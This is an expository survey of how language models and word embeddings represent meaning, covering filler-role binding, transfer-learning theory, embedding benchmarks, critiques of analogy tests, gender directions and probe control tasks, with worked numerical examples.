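A sentence's representation also needs to record which word has which role. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so adding up their word vectors gives the same result for both. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that networks combine the vector for each word, called the filler, with a vector for its role. Their proposal uses the tensor product, an older method that multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector.

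Suppose the vectors for "actor" and "chef" are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the vectors for the subject and object roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the tensor products put the subject in the first two places and the object in the last two. "The actor will see the chef" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1), and "The chef will see the actor" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). Other role vectors mix the numbers, but a linear operation can still recover the vector for the word in each role as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

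This structure explains why analogies can hold between whole sequences. Take four sequences of digits:

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

Replacing 1 with 5 as the second digit changes only one filler, so the other terms cancel when one representation is subtracted from the other. The difference is therefore the same whatever the other digits are, just as the gender offset between word vectors is constant when attributes act independently.

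Zhang and McCoy first tested the idea on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. Vector arithmetic ranked the right sequence first 99.2% of the time, with the input sequences kept among the possible answers. The filler-role formula explained about 94% of the variance in the vectors.

They then used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In three models designed to produce vectors for whole sentences, the formula explained more than 90% of the variance. In one of them, ModernBERT, offsets for the same change of word had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. In three language models, including Qwen3-8B, the formula explained more than 60% of the variance in the vectors at the full stop.

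The researchers supplied the roles themselves, and every sentence had the same three roles. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model has to find the subject before it can attach "plural" to it. These experiments don't test how a model finds the subject.

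## Why one representation helps on many tasks

A language model's context vectors encode grammatical number because number helps predict the next word. The same vectors are also useful for tasks the model was not trained on, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Learning a representation on one task and using it on another is called transfer.

Reusing a representation saves work when tasks share a difficult step. For example, three programs might judge from a photograph whether a fruit is ripe, whether it will survive a week in the post, and what a shop can charge for it. All three answers depend on a few variables, such as ripeness and size. Computing those variables from a million pixels is hard, but once a network has learned to do it, a program for each further task only has to combine a few numbers.

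### Learning the shared part once

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) traces learning several tasks together back to at least Caruana in 1997, and credits Baxter (2000) with the first general theory of transfer through a shared representation. In 2008, Collobert and Weston applied the idea to language by sharing one table of word vectors across several tasks. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues measured how much image networks gain from transferred layers.

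The early theories assumed that tasks come at random from a common pool. Under that assumption alone, more examples per source task can't always help, because a small random sample of tasks may miss something the new task needs. In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) replaced this assumption with conditions on the tasks themselves, which let them show that every source example helps in learning the representation.

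In their simplest model, each input x is a list of d numbers. There are k hidden variables, far fewer than d, and each is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. A table B with k rows and d columns holds the weights. The answer in task t is

y = w_t · (Bx) + noise

All tasks share the table B, and each task t has its own k weights, w_t. Training on T source tasks with n examples each finds the B and the T weight vectors that give the lowest total squared error. For the new task, the program keeps B fixed and fits only k new weights to the task's m examples.

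The excess error is the average squared difference between the program's predictions and the best possible ones. In units of the noise variance, and leaving out constant factors, its order of magnitude is

with the shared representation: kd/(nT) + k/m

without it: d/m

Each fraction is a number of unknowns divided by a number of examples. The table B has kd unknowns, and all nT source examples help determine them. The new task adds k unknowns and has m examples. A program that starts from scratch must determine d unknowns from the same m examples.

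Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, and there are 50 hidden variables, 10,000,000 source examples in total and 1,000 examples of the new task. Learning B contributes 500,000/10,000,000 = 0.05 and learning the new weights contributes 50/1,000 = 0.05, for a total of 0.1. Learning the new task from scratch gives 10,000/1,000 = 10, which in practice means failure, because there are ten unknowns for every example. To reach 0.1 without transfer, the program would need 100,000 examples of the new task instead of 1,000.

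The full theorem multiplies the first term by a logarithm, which is 11.5 if there are 100 source tasks with 100,000 examples each and the inputs vary equally in all directions. This raises the total to about 0.63, still far below 10. The theorem also requires at least twice as many source tasks as hidden variables, and many more examples per source task than there are numbers in an input.

Du and colleagues prove similar results for representations with many hidden variables, including a network with one hidden layer, if training keeps the weights small. Source training then makes the useful features large. If a useful feature is ten times as large as a useless one, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same influence on the new task. The usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so its penalty is a hundredth as large. With few examples, the program's predictions will therefore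 depend mostly on features that were useful for the source tasks.

### Source tasks have to be diverse

Training a network on a hundred tasks that all depend on a fruit's ripeness does not require it to represent the fruit's size, however many examples it gets. As Tripuraneni and colleagues explain, the answers to the source tasks are the only evidence about the hidden variables. If no source task depends on some variable, a representation that includes it fits the data no better than one with something irrelevant in its place, so transfer to a task that needs that variable is impossible.

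The number ν measures how diverse the source tasks are. For linear tasks, ν is the smallest value that the average of (w_t · v)² over the source tasks can take, where w_t is the vector of weights for task t and v is any direction of length 1 in the space of hidden variables. With two variables and two tasks whose weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), ν is 0.5. If the weights are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both tasks depend almost entirely on the first variable, and ν is 0.01.

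Tripuraneni and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error from learning the representation. The limit is proportional to 1/ν, so it is 50 times as large for the second pair of tasks. It is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per task, so making up for the lack of diversity would take 2,500 times as many examples per task. The error in real training may be smaller than this limit.

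*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) makes a similar point about models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. When such a model is trained on few source tasks with unlimited data on each, its error on those tasks can fall to zero while its performance on new tasks improves little. In the paper's experiments, though, a fairly small number of source tasks was often enough for transfer, especially when the new task resembled them.

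A single source task can be diverse if it has many possible answers. Du and colleagues note that their linear result also holds for one task with many classes, if the classes differ in enough ways. Next-word prediction has tens of thousands of possible answers, which depend on grammar, topic, tone and facts. The result doesn't cover language models, but by the same reasoning next-word prediction should be an unusually good source task.

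### Why next-word prediction helps with classification

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives a more direct explanation: many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. To classify a film review, one can add "This movie is" and compare the probabilities a language model gives to the next words. "Good" is more likely after a favourable review and "boring" after an unfavourable one. For news articles, one can add "This article is about". Without such a prompt, most of the probability goes to words that can start any sentence, such as "The", which reveal little about the review.

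More generally, a classifier can give every word in the vocabulary a weight v(w) and add up the weighted probabilities:

score = Σ_w v(w) P(w | text)

Suppose we score a text's sentiment by multiplying the probability of each possible next word by a weight and adding the results, with a positive score meaning "favourable". "Amazing" might get a larger weight than "good", and most words a weight of zero. If some set of weights works well, the label is a linear function of the next-word probabilities, and a model that has learned those probabilities has already learned most of what the task requires.

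Saunshi and colleagues prove that the classifier's loss is at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here τ is the loss the classifier would have with the true next-word probabilities, B is the largest weight it uses, and ε is the amount by which the model's next-word loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The number γ is 1 if the model's training text has the same distribution as the reviews, and smaller if reviews are only a small part of that text. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value halves the second term, so better next-word prediction lowers the upper bound on the classifier's loss.

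The formula also suggests why prompts help. If the words that indicate the answer get only 1% of the probability, the weights must be about 100 to produce a score of 1. If a prompt raises their share to 50%, weights of 2 are enough.

The formula is often useless as a numerical guarantee. With B = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the second term is 8.9, while a classifier that gives every review a score of zero has a loss of only 1 by one common measure. The bound is high because it allows for the case where all of the model's errors fall on film reviews. In a refined version, the term that replaces γ is close to 1 if the errors on reviews are typical of the errors elsewhere, and the second term drops to 0.28.

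A real model also has far fewer dimensions than words, so it can't learn every probability exactly. The theory for this case covers only classifiers in which a word's weight is a linear function of its output vector. Words with similar vectors then get similar weights. This does little harm with "good" and "great", which usually indicate the same label, but "good" and "bad" need output vectors that differ enough to get opposite weights.

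Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They kept all its weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier. One task was to decide whether sentences from film reviews were favourable, and the other was to sort news articles into four subjects. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Input to the classifier | Film reviews | Film reviews, with prompt | News | News, with prompt |
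|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context vector (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Probabilities of about 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| 768 random mixtures of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| Whole model retrained on the task | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

The probabilities of about 30 words contain most of what the classifier needs, which supports the explanation. Random mixtures do much worse, so having 768 numbers that depend on the probabilities isn't enough. The frozen context vector comes within four percentage points of fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model.

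But the context vector also does better than the theory can explain, so it evidently contains useful information that the theory doesn't cover. The theory's features are the average of the output vectors, weighted by each word's predicted probability, and they scored 83.3% on film reviews without a prompt. If the output vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, this average would be a linear function of the context vector. In GPT-2, the best linear function left 18% to 39% of the average's squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset.

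The same analysis connects transfer with similarity. When Saunshi and colleagues replaced part of the usual loss with a quadratic formula, they could solve for the best word vectors exactly. The solution consists of the strongest modes of a table that records how interchangeable each pair of words is in text. Two words that are equally likely in every context get identical vectors, so a classifier that learns a weight for one also applies it to the other.

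### Frozen features in current models

*DINOv3* (2025) provides broader evidence from an image model that Meta trained without class labels. The tests leave the model unchanged and use the vectors that its last layer computes for small patches of an image. Linear probes on these vectors label the parts of a scene and estimate depth. The same vectors can be used to match points between views, find objects and track them without training another layer. A small added network uses them to classify videos.

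*HUME* (2025) calls the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) the de facto standard for evaluating text embeddings. According to *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026), the original English version has 56 datasets in seven categories, including search, classification, clustering and rating how similar two sentences are. *BidirLM* (2026) explains that such benchmarks test general-purpose vectors without fine-tuning the model on data from each task. A multilingual version covers more than 250 languages.

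A single vector can be useful for many tasks, but how well it works varies by task. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) compares models that turn each input into one vector, in most cases of 768 or more numbers. Four of them had similar averages on the English benchmark, between 63.9 and 65.2. On programming code, the three with reported scores differed more, ranging from 68.8 to 78.7, and the highest scorer had the lowest English average.

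*SHELF* (2026) reports similar findings from other work. In a comparison of 26 embedding models with ten language models, the best overall scores were close, but the models' strengths on individual tasks differed sharply. In finance, a model's rank on general tasks didn't reliably predict its rank on financial ones. People who took 16 of the MTEB tests scored close to the best model on average.

This is strong evidence that one vector can serve many purposes. It is weaker evidence that this usefulness arises as a by-product, because developers now train many embedding models to produce good general-purpose vectors. Test data can also leak into training. *EmbeddingGemma 2* left out competing models trained on more than a quarter of the evaluation data, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

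### When the new task needs what the old one discarded

Training on one task can remove information that another task needs. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained networks with nine losses, froze them, and fitted linear classifiers on the last hidden layer for eight other sets of photographs.

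The researchers also measured class separation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. It is 1 if each class has shrunk to a point, as in neural collapse. The table gives results for four of the losses, with accuracies in per cent. "Cars" is a test of recognising car models.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
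|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

The standard loss gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best frozen features for most of the other tasks. Across all nine losses, features that separated the classes more tended to transfer worse (rank correlation −0.93).

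Raising only the temperature setting of the cosine loss had the same effect. At 0.08 instead of 0.05, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. Transfer can therefore get worse even when the classifier becomes no more accurate.

The likely reason is that these losses reduce the differences within each class. If one label covers two car models, a network can lower its loss by representing them alike, which leaves a later classifier little information to tell them apart. Greater separation can help when the old and new classes are the same. Slightly higher separation consistently did better on only one dataset, which covers 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes.

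Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference on cars, and the fine-tuned networks averaged between 85.1% and 86.4% over the eight datasets. The losses mainly affect the last layers, which fine-tuning changes a great deal, and leave the earlier layers similar. So the frozen features may lack information that the network as a whole can still recover from the image.

These experiments used medium-sized networks trained on class labels. Training without class labels, as in DINOv3, doesn't reward merging everything in a class in the same way, but it can still leave out information that a new task needs. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) tested embeddings of data tables and found that none did well on all tasks. General text embeddings often beat specialised models at judging similarity, but they captured a table's content much better than its structure.

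A high benchmark score doesn't rule out such gaps. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) points out that the usual tests check whether a vector supports the distinctions a particular task requires. It proposes giving the vector to another model and testing how much of the information needed to answer questions that model can recover.

### When transfer does harm

Reusing a representation can also give worse results than training from scratch. In the linear example, errors in the fixed table B contribute 0.05 to the excess error, however many examples of the new task there are. The error from training from scratch, d/m, keeps shrinking as examples are added. The two approaches have equal error at about 199,000 examples, and beyond that training from scratch does better. This estimate uses the formula outside the theorem's assumptions, which require the new task to have no more examples than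 each source task. Fine-tuning can avoid the problem because it lets B improve too.

A missing variable does more damage. Suppose a fruit's price depends equally on its ripeness and its country of origin, which vary independently, but the representation contains only ripeness. A linear classifier or regression on the frozen representation can explain at most half of the variation in price, even with unlimited data.

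Tasks that share a representation can also harm each other during training. Suppose a network has room for only one hidden variable and is trained on ten equally important tasks, nine that depend on colour and one that depends on shape. Representing colour reduces the total error most, so the network learns colour and fails the shape task, although it would have solved that task if trained on it alone. A wider representation would have room for both.

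### Reusable features and parallel offsets

Successful transfer doesn't show that a representation has parallel offsets. Suppose a network represents four kinds of object by four perpendicular vectors:

red square = (1, 0, 0, 0), red circle = (0, 1, 0, 0)

blue square = (0, 0, 1, 0), blue circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

This representation is as reusable as possible, because a linear classifier can learn all 16 ways of assigning "yes" or "no" to the four kinds. For example, the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) pick out the squares. But the offset from circle to square is (1, −1, 0, 0) for red objects and (0, 0, 1, −1) for blue ones, so the two offsets are perpendicular.

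A classifier trained only on red objects therefore learns nothing about the last two numbers and can only guess on blue ones.

Now suppose the network uses two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1. The offsets are perfectly parallel, and a classifier trained on red shapes works on blue ones without retraining. Vafidis and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to recognise ripe bananas and can then recognise ripe mangos. But this representation supports fewer tasks. A linear classifier can learn only 14 of the 16 assignments, because it cannot separate red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds.

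The two properties coincide when there are no spare dimensions. Suppose k hidden variables h vary independently, and a linear probe can recover all of them from a representation z of exactly k numbers:

h = Az + b

The table A must then be invertible, so z = A⁻¹(h − b). Changing one variable by a given amount therefore adds the same vector to z, whatever the other variables are. If z has more than k numbers, A has no inverse, and z can contain interactions that the probe ignores. The four perpendicular vectors are an example, since they use four numbers to represent two variables.

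One way to test whether a language model's offsets are parallel is to train a probe without a whole context, such as all blue objects, and then test it on that context. Yang and colleagues showed that the probe's error on the new context depends directly on how parallel the offsets are. This test is more informative than most transfer benchmarks, which don't settle the question because they train and test the classifier on the same kinds of examples. Accurate probes alone don't establish that the offsets are parallel either, because language models have thousands of dimensions.

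## What analogy tests and gender directions measure

The best-known evidence for parallel offsets comes from analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Vectors can score well on these questions even when a relation's offset differs from one word pair to the next, because the score also depends on other properties.

### How inconsistent offsets can give the right answer

The expected answer to "dog is to dogs as car is to what?" is "cars". To find an answer, the computer removes the three input words from the vocabulary and returns the remaining word with the highest cosine similarity to car − dog + dogs.

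In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) found that the test hardly works without the rule that removes the input words from the possible answers. He used word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and web text, and the same 19,544 questions that Korchinski and colleagues later used. When he allowed the input words as answers, the nearest word was the third input ("car" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second ("dogs") in 5%.

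The reason is geometric. Suppose the offsets of the two pairs both have length ℓ and their parallelism is α. The sum is then ℓ away from the third word and ℓ√(2 − 2α) away from the right answer, so the right answer is closer only if α is above 0.5. If α is 0.3, for example, the right answer is 1.18ℓ away, so the third word is closer.

Once the third word is out of the running, its closest neighbour often wins instead, and for many relations that neighbour is the expected answer. In this invented example, the offsets point in exactly opposite directions:

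dog = (5, 1), dogs = (5, 1.4), car = (1, 5), cars = (1, 4.6), truck = (2, 5)

The first offset is (0, 0.4) and the second is (0, −0.4). Adding the first to "car" gives (1, 5.4), which is farther from "cars" than "car" is. The nearest word to that point is "car", but the test excludes it and returns the next nearest, "cars". The test counts this answer as correct even though the plural has no consistent offset.

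Linzen tried simpler methods that don't use the full offset, to find out how much of the usual score comes from such cases. One returns the word nearest to "car" and ignores the first pair. Another looks for a word similar to both "dogs" and "car" and ignores "dog". The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for vectors trained with three window sizes.

| Method | 2 words on each side | 5 words | 10 words |
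|---|---|---|---|
| Full offset | 53 | 60 | 58 |
| Ignoring the first word | 12 | 31 | 32 |
| Nearest neighbour of the third word | 11 | 24 | 25 |

The full offset beat the simpler methods in every category, so it contributes something. But with the two wider windows, a method that ignored the first word still got about half of the score. The narrowest window had the lowest score but gained the most from the offset, so anyone comparing raw scores would have picked the wrong vectors as the most regular.

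The results also varied greatly by relation. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of the third word was correct 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. A high score for plurals may therefore mean only that "cars" lies close to "car". For superlatives, such as "bad" and "worst", the simple methods did poorly, so the offset matters more there.

Reversing the questions is another check, because a consistent offset should work equally well in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, understandably, since a state has many cities, but it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and their countries, which match one to one. The categories where accuracy changed most tended to be those where the nearest-neighbour method's accuracy also changed most (correlation 0.72),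 which suggests that the words' neighbourhoods caused much of the difference.

### Measuring the offsets directly

The standard set of questions is also unbalanced. It has 4,524 questions about the capitals of the world but only 506 about gender, so a good overall score may mostly reflect geography. In 2016, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published a broader set, BATS, with 40 relations and 50 word pairs each. Accuracy was much higher on inflections, such as "walk" and "walked", than on relations of meaning. A year later, Rogers, Drozd and Li found that accuracy was correlated with how similar the two words in a pair were. In one example, the offsets in failed analogies were about as parallel as those in successful ones.

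These criticisms don't establish whether the regularity is missing or the test measures it badly. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) compared the offsets directly. The table shows the results for word2vec on the four types of relation in BATS.

| Type of relation | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with input words allowed | Average parallelism | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
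| Inflection (walk, walked) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Word formation (teach, teacher) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Facts (France, Paris) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, opposites) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Average parallelism is below 0.5 for all four types, which fits Linzen's finding that the test usually returns an input word unless the rules forbid it. (Facts are an exception, probably because the right answer is sometimes one of the input words, as when two animals make the same sound.)

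Parallelism can also be misleading. Offsets may be partly parallel just because one group of words lies in a different region from another. If all countries are in one region and all capitals in another, the offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris have a similar direction, although both pairs are wrong. When Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each factual relation, the average parallelism fell only from 0.20 for the correct pairs to 0.17. When they combined words from different factual relations, it rose to 0.26. For random words it was zero.

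Pairing consistency removes this effect. It is the probability that two offsets between correctly paired words are more parallel than two offsets from a shuffled set, so chance is 0.5. Inflections score 0.85, so word2vec does encode them as directions, even if the offsets are far from identical. For facts the score is 0.56, so most of the apparent regularity comes from the positions of the two groups.

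The usual test can rank models in the wrong order. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency of six sets of vectors, at 0.92 for inflections and 0.67 for facts. In the usual test, it scored only 36.0% and 5.6%. Word2vec scored higher on both, although its offsets are less regular.

### Analogies that people make

In 1973, long before word2vec, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed a theory of human reasoning in which analogies form parallelograms, and tested it on a small set of animal names. In 2020, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested the theory on much more varied analogies in *Parallelograms revisited*, using vectors from word2vec and GloVe.

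In the first experiments, people completed questions such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?". The most popular answer to each question accounted for only about half of the responses on average. The researchers then ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to the result of the vector arithmetic, and again by similarity to the third word alone. Where the two methods ranked a human answer differently, similarity alone ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. For the most popular answers, the arithmetic did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance.

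Participants may have answered with a similar word because that takes less effort, so in another experiment they saw two complete pairs and rated how similar the relations were on a scale from 1 to 7. The parallelism of the offsets predicted their ratings well for pairs of a worker and a tool, such as "farmer" and "tractor", but failed for synonyms and opposites. Synonym pairs have no obvious direction in common. Words like "car" and "auto" are related because their vectors are close together, whatever the direction of the offset between them.

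Two further experiments found patterns that no fixed offset can reproduce. The cosine similarity of two offsets is the same in either order, but human judgements can depend on the order. People rated the similarity of two relations 4.76 on average when they saw "angry" and "smile" before "exhausted" and "run", but 2.36 in the reverse order. Angry people tend not to smile, just as exhausted people tend not to run, but someone who sees "exhausted" and "run" first may think that running causes exhaustion. Order made a significant difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

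People also accept "nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" and "mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole", but not "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole". The first analogy relies on a mother caring for her baby, and the second on her being its parent. If the mother-baby offset were nearly parallel to both of the others, those two could not differ much in direction. People's ratings broke a version of this rule in nine of twelve such sets, though the researchers had picked the sets expecting this.

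These results are evidence against parallelograms as a theory of human analogy, but they don't show that constant offsets describe word vectors poorly. Peterson and colleagues also note that context-dependent vectors might avoid the problem, since the vector for "mother" could vary with the relation being considered.

### What a gender direction contains

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) made analogies a popular demonstration of social bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the offsets between paired words such as "she" and "he", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They used this gender direction to measure how far words such as occupation names lay toward its female or male end.

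An analogy is a poor way to demonstrate such a bias. The best-known example is "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", but the test excludes its input words as answers, so it cannot return "doctor". It has to return another word, however small the difference between the sexes, and "nurse" is likely simply because it is close to "doctor". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot made this objection in 2020. If swapping "man" and "woman" still gives "nurse", the gender offset did not produce that answer.

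The vectors can still be biased even if the analogy is bad evidence for it. A more direct measure projects each word onto the gender direction. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) builds the direction from five pairs: man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl. If m and f are the vectors of a pair, each scaled to length 1, the calculation is

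g = the average of (m − f) over the five pairs, scaled to length 1

score of a word = cos(word, g)

A positive score means that the word is on the male side. Scoring a word this way requires no vocabulary search and has no input words to exclude, so it avoids the faults of the analogy test. Raw scores aren't directly comparable between language models, so the researchers rescale each model's scores by their average and spread over about 40,000 words, then average the results from 12 models.

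Such a score is harder to interpret. "Aunt" and "nurse" could both score −0.3, although only an aunt is female by definition. At least three things affect which words occur near "she" and "her".

Grammar can affect where a word falls along a gender direction. Pronouns have to agree with the nouns they stand for, and in languages such as French every noun has a gender. The French noun "table" is feminine, so it occurs with "la", and a gender direction estimated from French text could put it on the female side. The people a text mentions also matter. If most of the nurses mentioned in a corpus are women, "nurse" will occur near "she" even if no writer makes any assumption about nurses in general. Finally, writers may associate an activity or a trait with women regardless of whom the text is about, for example by describing nursing and motherhood in the same terms.

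The direction combines all of these in proportions that depend on the corpus. A score therefore describes the text, and we can't infer from it alone what share of nurses are women or what people believe about them. For instance, newspapers may mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unusual.

Removing the gender direction doesn't remove all gender associations either. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed subtracting it from words that aren't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", so that they score zero on it. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg took words that had leaned strongly male or female before such a correction and ran a clustering algorithm on their corrected vectors. The algorithm still largely separated the two groups.

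A small invented example shows how this can happen. The first number is the position on the gender direction, and the other two stand for different kinds of context.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.8, 0.1) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
| captain | (0.4, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.8) |
| engineer | (0.4, 0.2, 0.7) | (0, 0.2, 0.7) |

The correction reduces the distance between "nurse" and "captain" from 1.27 to 0.99, but "nurse" and "receptionist" are still only 0.14 apart. The words form the same two groups as before, because the contexts that distinguish the occupations are correlated with gender. A later classifier could use those contexts to recover much of the gender information the correction was meant to remove.

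In Korchinski and colleagues' model, gender has its own direction only because attributes act independently. When a trait or occupation is correlated with one gender, the measured gender direction includes part of that trait or occupation, and vice versa.

### Overlapping directions in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline found the same kind of overlap in the input tables of three of Google's Gemma 3 language models (*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, 2025). They built 28 directions, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each from ten pairs of opposites, and projected 301 words onto them. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated the same words.

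For each scale, the correlation between the projections and the average human ratings was between 0.3 and 0.7. The directions therefore contain information about what people associate with words, but even the best one leaves about half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

Many of the directions also overlapped, with cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3. Pairs that overlapped more tended to be more closely linked in people's ratings (correlation 0.76). For example, people tend to describe soft things as kind. When the researchers transformed the space to remove correlations between its dimensions, the average match with human ratings fell by about 20%. Some of the overlap is thus part of what the model has learned about the words.

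The overlap also affects the model's answers. The researchers moved the vector for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". The more two directions overlapped, the more a change along one shifted the answers about the other. In the smallest model, the shift was about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

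In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the work with the context-dependent vectors in the middle layers of two Llama models, using 360 words and 32 scales. The correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The three strongest patterns among the 32 directions accounted for more than 45% of their variation in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. They would have accounted for 9% if the directions had all been perpendicular.

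Changes along one direction again spread to others in proportion to their overlap. This spillover was much smaller in the larger model, but so was the effect on the intended scale, so the larger model's directions are not necessarily more independent. Kozlowski and Boutyline note that in older word vectors the masculine–feminine direction overlaps with others in ways that reflect gender bias. Shifting a model's vectors along a gender direction may therefore also change its answers about traits that are not defined by gender.

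### Similar arrangements without a shared offset

A model can represent a relation consistently even when the offsets are almost perpendicular. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 2B's representations of phrases for states of water with its representations of temperatures. For example, "icy water" corresponds to 1 °C and "boiling water" to 100 °C. To get a vector for each concept, they averaged the model's internal vectors over texts that mention the concept and subtracted the average for texts that don't. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures.

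They then calculated 49 offsets from colder to warmer water words, and the matching offsets between temperatures. The average cosine similarity between matching offsets was only 0.07. Adding the offset from 1 °C to 100 °C to "icy water" would therefore not give "boiling water", and an analogy test would not detect the relation.

The researchers compared the pattern of similarities between offsets in one domain with the pattern in the other, rather than comparing offsets across the two domains. For example, the step from icy to boiling water might be more similar to the step from cold to hot than to the step from cool to warm. They checked whether the step from 1 °C to 100 °C is likewise more similar to the step from 8 °C to 55 °C than to the step from 15 °C to 35 °C. Over all pairs of offsets, the rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62.

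That number should be compared with a baseline, because two offsets that start or end at the same word are similar whatever the words mean. When the researchers randomly reassigned the water words to temperatures, the average correlation was still 0.31, but fewer than one in a thousand random assignments gave a correlation as high as the correct one. The result also held in two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3.

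The same method gave mixed results for other analogies. The arrangement of words for war, such as "attack" and "surrender", matched that of words for argument, such as "criticise" and "concede", even though the texts used the war words only literally. Words for size and importance also matched. The match between food and ideas was fragile, and in one layer of Gemma it was no longer significant when a single pair of words was left out. Among five professions with corresponding roles, such as doctor and patient or lawyer and client, only two of the ten pairs of professions matched clearly better than chance, but with six roles per profession the test had little power to detect a match.

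The researchers had to specify in advance which words correspond, so the method can check a proposed analogy but can't discover one. A positive result shows only that the two arrangements are similar. Cowley and colleagues suggest that this similarity makes it easy for a model to compare the two domains, but they did not test whether the models use the similarity.

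## What structure in a representation shows about the model

A gender direction or a circle of months may be important to how a model computes its output, or it may be a trace of the training text that later layers don't use. Finding the structure doesn't show which is true. Four claims about such structure are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The representation contains the property | A simple classifier recovers it, and does much worse on a made-up property |
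| The model uses the property | Changing the representation changes the model's answers in the expected way |
| The model applies it consistently | It works in cases unlike those in the training data |
| Other models share it | Models trained separately arrange the same items in the same way |

A probe might find the plural in the context vector after "The keys to the cabinet" even if the model chooses the verb without using it. Or the model might use the plural to choose "are", but only in sentences like those it was trained on. Another model might store number differently.

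### Reading a property with a probe

A probe's accuracy can be misleading because the probe itself learns from the labelled examples. If the representation identifies each word, a large enough probe can memorise every word's label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. They compared this with a control task that gives each word a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The probe has to memorise these labels word by word because they follow no rule of grammar. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

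| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

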